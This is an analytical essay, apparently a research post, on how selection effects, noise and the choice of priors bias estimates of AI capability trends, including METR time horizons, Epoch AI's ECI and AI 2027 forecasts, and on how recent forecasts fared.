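estimate = 0.41 × 3 + 0.59 × 1.7 = 2.2 doublings a year

The estimated slope is 2.2 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of about 5.4 months instead of 4. If the true rate stays the same and the prior is right, 2.2 is also the best guess for the slope through next year's releases, so the fitted trend should slow down. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 3.0 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 4 to 8 months.

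The estimated doubling time depends heavily on how much the analyst thinks the pace of progress can change. It is 6.3 months with a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and 4.5 months with one of 1.0. It may be hard to choose between these priors using the long-run data, because they might contain only one or two changes of pace.

If another six models arrive over the following year and the slope is still 3, the standard error falls to 0.23, B falls to 0.17 and the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months. So if a steep trend is real, about a year of new releases should be enough to outweigh moderate shrinkage toward the prior.

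This calculation assumes that nobody chose the six releases, or the window, for being steep.

### Plotting only record-setting models

Most trend charts show only the models that set a record when they came out. Because of the winner's curse, these models' scores are too high on average. If the average overestimate stays constant over time, it raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

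The slope is too steep if the luck grows over time. This happens at the start of any series, because the first model sets the record automatically and later ones have to beat it. It also happens if releases become more frequent, so that more models could set a record by luck, or if measurements become noisier, as METR's did when models approached the limit of its task suite.

In the extreme case where developers release ten equally capable models in a year and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, the record rises by an average of 0.77 doublings between the first release and the last, even though true progress is zero. The effect is much smaller when real progress is fast compared with the noise, because most of the leading developers' new models then set records anyway.

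Some of the rises in Epoch AI's list of record ECI scores could easily be luck. The record among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026. Three of those rises were smaller than 1 point, and the models that set those three records had 90% intervals about 4 to 6 points wide. Such small rises have little effect on the slope, though, because the record rose 26 points in total.

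Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks whether the choice of models matters by using four versions of the data, and its main conclusions hold in all of them. The first version uses models that set a record. The second uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two track the best available score day by day, and one of these draws a straight line between successive records so that a faster release schedule doesn't look like faster progress.

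Analysts can only make this check on models that somebody has tested. METR says on its time horizons page that it may skip some releases. When it introduced the larger version 1.1 of its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to affect the trend. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it means METR has already selected models before anyone fits a trend line.

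### Choosing where the acceleration starts

Even if progress has been steady, noise in the scores will make it look slower before some dates and faster after them. An analyst who searches for the breakpoint with the largest acceleration will pick one of these dates and overestimate the acceleration, because the earlier slope comes out too low and the later one too high. The search also makes the usual significance test too lenient. Testing ten independent breakpoints at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

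A one-off jump in capability can also look like a faster trend. If a model gains 4 points over its predecessors halfway through a one-year window, with many releases before and after it, the jump adds about 6 points a year to the fitted slope. The improvement is real, but extrapolating the slope would wrongly repeat the gain every year.

Epoch AI used a breakpoint analysis to estimate that the ECI frontier accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. It warns that the earliest scores, from before 2023, are very uncertain. The same method gave a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI links both accelerations to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the ECI breakpoint. The date of a break is hard to estimate from so few models, so this gap isn't strong evidence against the explanation.

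Epoch AI's April 2026 report on acceleration guards better against breakpoints that arise by chance. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line, a line with a breakpoint and several curves that bend upward, and measures how well each one predicts later models. It then adds one more observation and repeats the process. A breakpoint that fits the early data only by chance should predict the later data badly. Epoch AI chose in advance to use the average error over the next six months as the main measure.

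On three of the four capability measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Splitting the data by model type avoids searching for the best date to split it, although by April 2026 it was already obvious that reasoning models had done well. Epoch AI admits that the categories aren't clean, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI concludes that progress sped up but doesn't settle on a precise growth rate.

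A more recent claim of acceleration is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, and internal evidence. The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

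dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published AECI chart to see how much the choice of models and lines matters. Leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, and allowing a jump when its larger Mythos models arrived, reduced the increase in slope from 1.9 times to 1.63. METR had already argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, and dprkay's version agrees, since it needs both a jump and a faster trend. The lower figure is well inside METR's interval. The acceleration is probably real, but its size depends on a few models and on how much of their improvement the analyst treats as a one-off.

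### Picking the steepest benchmark

Choosing the steepest of several trends biases the estimated slope upward. Suppose eight benchmarks all have a true rate of 1.7 doublings a year, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.60. On average, the steepest estimate will be 0.85 too high, at about 2.55. A doubling time of 7 months would then look like 4.7 months, even if every benchmark had a fair set of models and nobody searched for a breakpoint.

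The remedy is to report all the trends, or to shrink each slope toward the average. Epoch AI reported all four of its measures, including an index based on WeirdML V2 that showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

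The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. The gap between these fields and others could be entirely real, and shrinking the fast trends toward the slow ones would then hide it. Quoting the programming trend as the trend for AI in general would be a mistake.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this happens with METR's chart. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark horizons, which Naam infers from ECI scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These are differences in level, and a constant factor of 33 would not change the doubling time. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June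 to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This is better evidence about the slope, but it covers only four months. Six measurements over that period, with the scatter used above, would give the slope a standard error of 1.8 doublings a year.

### METR's doubling times since 2025

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR first estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The evidence for acceleration was mixed, because without the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the full-period rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the possible faster rate was a doubling every 3 to 5 months, based on only six data points.

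By August 2025 the faster pace looked more credible. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026 METR published estimates for several windows, using both its original suite and version 1.1.

| Releases included | Suite | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
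|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 2.2 |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 3.4 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The rate rises by 0.9 doublings a year from the first row to the third, and more than half of that rise comes from the new suite rather than the later window. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR also used fewer models with the new suite. So if we read the fall in doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 as a like-for-like comparison, we overstate how much progress sped up. But the original suite also shows a rate of 3.4 for releases since 2024, so the new tasks can't account for the whole acceleration.

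In November 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, after changing its task suite again. The new tasks are much longer, which may again explain part of the drop from 4.3 months. The estimate gives no sign of a return to 7 months. Press reports sometimes mix up these estimates. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, which showed about seven months.

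Shrinkage would have predicted poorly in this case. The illustrative example is close to what an analyst could have calculated in early 2025, with six data points, a recent doubling time of about 4 months and a long-run doubling time of 7 months. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on version 1.1, and uses each rate to project the horizon at two later releases.

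| Assumed doubling time | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run rate) | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 5.4 months (shrunken rate) | 3.2 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 4 months (recent rate) | 4.7 hours | 7.2 hours |
| METR's measurement | 5.3 hours | about 12 hours |

The recent rate gave the best prediction both times but was still too low. The shrunken rate beat the long-run rate, but its predictions were only 60% and 36% of the measured horizons. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but even the common-slope curve's estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes is well above the shrunken prediction. Cotra's forecast for 2026, which stayed fairly close to the long-run trend, also soon looked too low.

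The shrinkage formula was fine, but the prior was wrong. A 3.6-month doubling time means 3.3 doublings a year, and a prior centered on 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a rate that high a chance of less than one in a thousand. The prior treated 2025 as another draw from the same distribution as the years before reasoning models, although developers had just changed how they trained their models. A more cautious prior would have left some probability for such a break, but the analyst would still have had to guess how much, which is easier in hindsight.

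By January 2026 the choice of prior mattered less. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, in version 1.1, was 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard error of about 0.29 doublings a year. Under the same prior, B is 0.25 and shrinkage lengthens the doubling time only from 4.3 months to 4.8. The standard error is still somewhat too small, because METR's interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for which models developers happened to release.

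Two known problems with time horizons do little to explain the steep trend. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which may have made progress look faster while the frontier was passing through it, from GPT-4 in 2023 until some time before Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But the growth in the table happened above one hour, where their curve is close to METR's straight line.

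Growth could still slow for reasons other than luck. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year in early 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power and could no longer grow faster than total spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. If one comes in 2027, it will be a real change in the rate of progress. It will partly match the forecast of an analyst who shrank the slope toward a 7-month doubling time, but it won't show that luck had inflated the earlier slope.

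### The ECI's growth rate

Epoch AI's headline growth rates for the ECI are 14 points a year for reasoning models, starting in September 2024, and 6 for non-reasoning models. The first figure is fairly precise. A straight line fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 has a slope of 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6, and the scatter around the line is only 1.2 points. The standard error is a little too small because successive records aren't independent, but the slope would still be clearly above 6 if the error were twice as large.

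The figure of 6 is much less reliable. It comes from ten models, nine of them from the year after February 2024. The other is the original GPT-4, from March 2023, which largely determines the slope because its date is so far from the rest. Removing GPT-4 raises the fitted slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then look only about 1.3 times as fast, instead of more than twice as fast.

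Dropping GPT-4 would be a mistake, since almost a year without a better model is evidence that progress was slow in 2023. But the non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which had a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, now lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. If the other nine scores stayed the same, that change would raise the slope from 6.4 to 8.2. The recent rate is therefore easier to estimate than the size of the acceleration, because the estimate of the acceleration also includes the error in the earlier rate.

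The late-2026 records test the reasoning trend on new models. The last six records up to June 2026 rose by about 17 points a year. They covered only seven months, so with the same scatter as the longer series, the standard error of that rate was about 2.4 points a year. In June an analyst could reasonably have attributed the difference between 17 and the longer trend of 14 to chance, and a shrunken estimate would have been close to the longer trend.

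Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. Extending the line at 14 points a year to that date gives about 168, and extending the steeper line through the last six records gives about 170. Both estimates were too low, but the steeper line was closer. From June to November the record rose at about 27 points a year.

Epoch AI's change of method in between made no notable difference to frontier models' scores, but new benchmark results can move a score by a few points, and a record score is more likely to be too high than too low. Fable 5.2 would still be above both lines if its score were 3 points too high. The rate of 27 points a year is less certain because it depends on two models five months apart. If their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the rate would have a standard error of nearly 7. It needs a lot of shrinkage, but shrinking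 it all the way to 14 would be unwise.

The ECI and METR's horizons measure mostly the same developers' models, and both rely heavily on programming tasks. They are therefore closer to one example of a lasting acceleration than to two independent ones, and one example can't show how often steep trends last in general.

### Uncertainty about the curve

A standard error for a slope assumes that the trend is a straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* drops that assumption. It fits a Bayesian IRT model to METR's results from version 1.1, up to GPT-5.2, and estimates the models' abilities and the trend over time together. It tries four shapes for the trend in ability:

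- linear, which means steady exponential growth in the time horizon
- quadratic, which means the doubling time keeps getting shorter
- a power law, which can bend either way but bends upward on these data
- saturating, an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit the existing data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about 6 points on a log-probability scale, and their predicted success rates are almost equally well calibrated. But they predict very different dates for reaching future time horizons at 50% success. In the table, each date is the average prediction, followed by a 95% interval.

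| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

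The linear row shows the uncertainty about the slope. Its doubling time is 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, so the predicted dates span 14 months for the one-month horizon and 28 months for the 125-year one. The differences between rows show the uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The average dates from the linear and quadratic curves are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year one. This comparison leaves out the saturating curve, which gives no date.

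Shrinking the slope helps only with uncertainty about the slope. An analyst who pulls a doubling time of 4.3 months toward 7 months is still fitting a straight line, so the reported interval ignores every other shape. More releases over the same period would make the slope more precise, but they might not show whether the line bends, because the four curves differ mainly at horizons no model has reached. A long-range interval therefore needs to combine several curves, with weights that come mostly from prior judgment. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

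All the intervals are probably too narrow, since the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that data going back to 2019 might rule out some of the curves. When the author added the older models, all four curves still fitted about equally well, but none matched a visible kink in the trend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024.

This result is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that a single straight line predicts METR's horizons worse than the alternatives. Epoch AI's best fit was two straight lines with a break between them, which none of the four smooth curves allows. The main data in the reanalysis start near that break, so a single line can fit most of them well. Both results are consistent with a change of pace in 2024 followed by steady exponential growth, and also with growth that is still speeding up.

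Whether a trend bends also depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for heating. Stretching the top of a scale can make a straight line curve upward without changing how the models rank. This is less of a problem for time horizons if the question is when AI will complete month-long tasks, because the chart already measures task length. It is a serious problem for claims that AI in general is improving twice as fast as before.

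Releases over the next few years should narrow down which curve fits best, but perhaps not quickly. A one-month horizon in mid-2027 would be strong evidence against the linear trend, whose interval for that milestone starts in March 2028. If the milestone came in the summer of 2028, it would fall inside the intervals for all three curves that reach it.

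## Which forecasts went wrong, and would shrinkage have helped?

Shrinkage would have corrected some exaggerated results on small tests, but it would have made most recent forecasts of AI progress worse. Forecasters who stayed closest to the long-run trend in 2025 and 2026 generally predicted too little progress. Some other errors had little to do with chance, so a shrinkage factor calculated from sampling error could not have removed them.

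### Gains on a 30-question exam

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has only 30 questions a year, but AI developers often use it to show that a new way of training reasoning models works. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of these methods in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran each model ten times on the 2024 and 2025 exams, with the same software and type of hardware throughout.

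Nine of the models began as the same small DeepSeek model, which scored 28.7% on the 2024 exam and 22.3% on the 2025 one. Their developers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives each model's gain over the original, in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
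| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 0.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other mathematics tests. In the retest, the three models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on the 2024 exam. (The L1 models' low scores are less surprising, because their developers wanted shorter answers rather than better ones.)

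Luck between runs is an obvious possible explanation, but probably a weaker one for the original Open-RS results. A single run of one of these nine models typically missed the model's own ten-run average by 5 or 6 points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that most comparisons on the 2025 exam use a single run, and that even two sets of five runs can suggest different conclusions. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original Open-RS results as averages over 32 answers per question, which would reduce the run-to-run error to about 1 point.

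Differences in set-up are a more plausible explanation. In the retests, one Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and changing the temperature moved some models' scores by up to 15 points. If a developer tests a new model under good settings and the baseline under worse ones, the effect of the settings can look like an improvement in the model.

Shrinkage would have helped only if the noise variance included differences in set-up. In the retest, the true gains had a variance of about 14 squared points around an average of 2.6. If run-to-run error is the only noise, the noise variance V is about 1, the shrinkage factor B is 0.07, and a reported gain of 12 points shrinks only to 11. Adding a set-up error with a standard deviation of 5 points raises B to 0.65 and shrinks the same gain to 6. That factor would also cut DeepScaleR's gain from 8.3 points to 4.6,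 although that gain held up on both exams.

The models' gains also regressed toward the mean between the two exams. From the 2024 exam to the 2025 exam, the nine models kept on average a little over half of their distance from the group's average gain, or about 40% without DeepScaleR. If run-to-run noise in the ten-run averages had been the only cause, they would have kept more than 80%. Most of the regression must have come from the choice of questions, or from developers tuning their methods to the 2024 exam.

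Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute it to tuning, which they call overfitting. Their best evidence comes from two methods applied to a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on the 2024 exam but lost 0.9 on the 2025 one, and Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.1. But by Wang's rule of thumb, the choice of 30 questions alone would typically shift the gap between two such models by about 6 points. The average gain of the nine DeepSeek-based models fell only from 2.6 points to 1.8, so tuning can't have helped that group much overall.

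Some large gains were real. OpenThinker, a model trained on worked solutions, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on the 2024 exam and 18.7 on the 2025 exam. Shrinking those gains toward the average for the reinforcement-learning methods would have hidden that improvement.

### A time horizon predicted from four scores

In February 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, one forecaster tried to predict its 50% time horizon before METR had measured it. The forecaster added newer benchmarks to the ECI's data, refitted the IRT model on ten of them, and regressed METR's horizons on ability for eight models from 2025. The regression matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among those eight models, so this did not test its predictions.

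Opus 4.6 had only four usable scores. One was an extremely high result on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the ten benchmarks according to the fit. That score pushed the predicted horizon far above 7.9 hours, the average guess in an online poll. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the benchmarks its model did best on, and settled on a forecast of about 8.7 hours.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results, and refitting with these made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved well ahead of both, with an estimate of 11 hours. One new model changed the order because so few models had been tested on the hardest benchmarks. A prior on benchmark difficulty, like the one on slopes in the new ECI, would have made the estimates steadier.

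The forecaster's prediction of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 was lower than both METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours and its corrected estimate of 12, though it was close to the 8 hours 20 minutes that the common-slope curve gives. Even measured against 12 hours, the error was about two months of progress at a doubling every 4 months. Discounting the ARC-AGI-2 score was reasonable given what the forecaster knew, but it seems to have moved the forecast away from METR's published figure.

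The forecaster also planned to lower the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because METR's measurement of Gemini 3 Pro had been 18.5% below its fitted value. One earlier model is weak evidence that a developer's models tend to fall below their fitted values. If the noise in such gaps is twice as large as the real differences between developers, B is 0.8 and the estimate should be lowered by about 4%.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

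The best-known forecast that was too low dates from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict progress on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had built. The best score at the time was 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025.

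Sampling error contributed almost nothing to the miss, because MATH has 5,000 test problems. The result was in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution, so the problem was more than a poor central guess. The forecasting website limited how wide a distribution could be, but Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. That forecast gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

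Shrinking the MATH forecast toward a slower trend would have made it worse, but a better target was available. A reader pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. That is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, compared with the 0.7 that the forecasters predicted for MATH. Averaging the two gains would have produced a MATH forecast of 27%, which is still much too low, and the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the result. But a collection of first-year gains on new benchmarks would at least have shown that jumps of this size happen.

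MATH had the largest of the four forecast errors, so citing it alone overstates how far off the forecasts were overall. MMLU reached about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a set of video clips and slower than expected on a set of deliberately altered images.

The following year's forecasts were much better. Steinhardt made his own in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

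### Year-end forecasts for 2026

Forecasters made a similar error in 2026, although they had a long trend to work from. Between 20 April and 11 May, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public forecast what METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

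On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR posted an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median forecast implies a doubling time of about 7.1 months, and the superforecasters' median implies about 6.9. Both match METR's original long-run trend almost exactly, as if the panel had given no weight to the faster growth since 2024. The table shows what the forecast would have been at other growth rates from the same starting point.

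| Assumed doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 5.4 months (partly shrunken) | 4.4 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |

Some of the jump in May could have been luck. But if the true horizon was only 2.5 hours, and growth then slowed to a doubling every 7 months, it would still reach about 5.4 hours by the end of the year.

The panel expected even slower progress in its longer-range forecasts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of 8 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours reaches 8 hours in about 17 months. Shrinkage toward the historical trend can't explain that forecast. The experts must have expected growth to slow well below its long-run rate, or thought that the question set a higher bar than METR's horizon does.

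Cotra's forecast used much less shrinkage and was still too low. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth had possibly been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15. The median implies a doubling time of a little over 5 months, close to the 5.4 months in the shrinkage example.

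Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, nearly the forecast's 20th percentile for December. By early March the forecast looked "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The starting point was also noisy. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On a log scale, the standard error is about 0.9 doublings, so a forecast could have been off by a factor of nearly 2 even if its growth rate was exactly right.

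When measurements are this noisy, a forecaster needs a rule for deciding when good results are probably not just luck. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example. When Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex both beat expectations, the author changed little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 also beat expectations, the author made a larger revision. If errors were independent, three releases in a row would land more than one standard error above an unbiased forecast by chance about once in 250 tries. METR's errors are not independent, because the models are tested on the same tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that, though still much stronger than the evidence from any one release.

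Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 had more mixed results. Progress on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was faster than the average forecast, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Todd's 18 months cover a single period of fast growth, so they don't show that forecasters are always too cautious.

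### AI 2027 and its critics

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), by contrast, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* gives the supporting calculations. One of its methods extends METR's 80% horizon until it reaches the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. One author put that level at 1.5 months of human work and another at 10 years.

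The calculation starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version the doubling time stays constant. In the other, which had a weight of 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

time for n doublings = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months, however large n becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. The next table gives the months needed to reach each threshold, counting a month of work as 167 hours and excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

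| First doubling | Later doublings | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 |
| 5.4 months | 10% shorter each time | 35 | 44 |
| 4.5 months | Same length | 45 | 73 |
| 5.4 months | Same length | 54 | 88 |
| 7 months | Same length | 70 | 114 |

Using shrinkage to raise the estimated doubling time from 4.5 months to 5.4 delays the thresholds by 6 to 15 months. Removing the 10% shortening delays them by 16 to 44 months. The shape of the curve therefore affects the dates more than moderate shrinkage of its slope does, and METR's data provide little evidence about the shape.

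This was the central criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the blogger titotal published in June 2025. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast also treated the 15-minute starting point and the 10% shortening as exact, although the shortening is one of the most influential numbers in the calculation. The blogger also argued that the recent speed-up might be noise or temporary, and that forecasters should estimate the long-run rate instead of the current one.

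AI Futures Project accepted several of these points in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. One bug had made the model predict the superhuman coder about 9 months too early. Fixing everything titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved one author's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

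The forecasters also agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence of a curve that keeps getting steeper, but they kept that curve for two other reasons. First, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Second, they think the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, transfer between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. Neither argument shows when the steepening should start, and one forecaster guessed that it would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

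METR's later results allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. By 8 May 2026, a little over 14 months later, the record 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. A doubling time of 7 months predicts about 1 hour for that date, and 5.4 months predicts 1 hour 36 minutes. The constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts 2 hours 20 minutes, and the version in which doubling times shorten predicts 3 hours 14 minutes.

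titotal was right that the evidence was thin, but following the advice to use the long-run rate would have produced a much worse forecast. The close match for the steepening curve proves little, because it depends on one record-setting model and METR changed its tasks and curve-fitting in between.

The full scenario predicted faster progress than this one trend because it included AI speeding up research. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

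### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters changed their minds repeatedly after the exchange with titotal. In December 2025 they put the doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the original model had, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before full automation.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included the new horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and METR's new task suite.

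The doubling time had thus returned to roughly its April 2025 value within a year. A single release seems to have contributed to the temporary change. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had led Kokotajlo to think a return to the 7-month trend was likely. Shrinking toward the forecasters' own earlier estimate, rather than the long-run average, would have helped here.

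The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explicitly corrects for an unusually good model. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, or a doubling about every 2 months. But the second survey came just after the Mythos model, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The forecasters therefore asked when a model on the trend line would have reached the same level, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo went further and used 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

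Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

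One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. The median arrival date in these futures is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This filter gives METR's estimate nearly full weight, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times.

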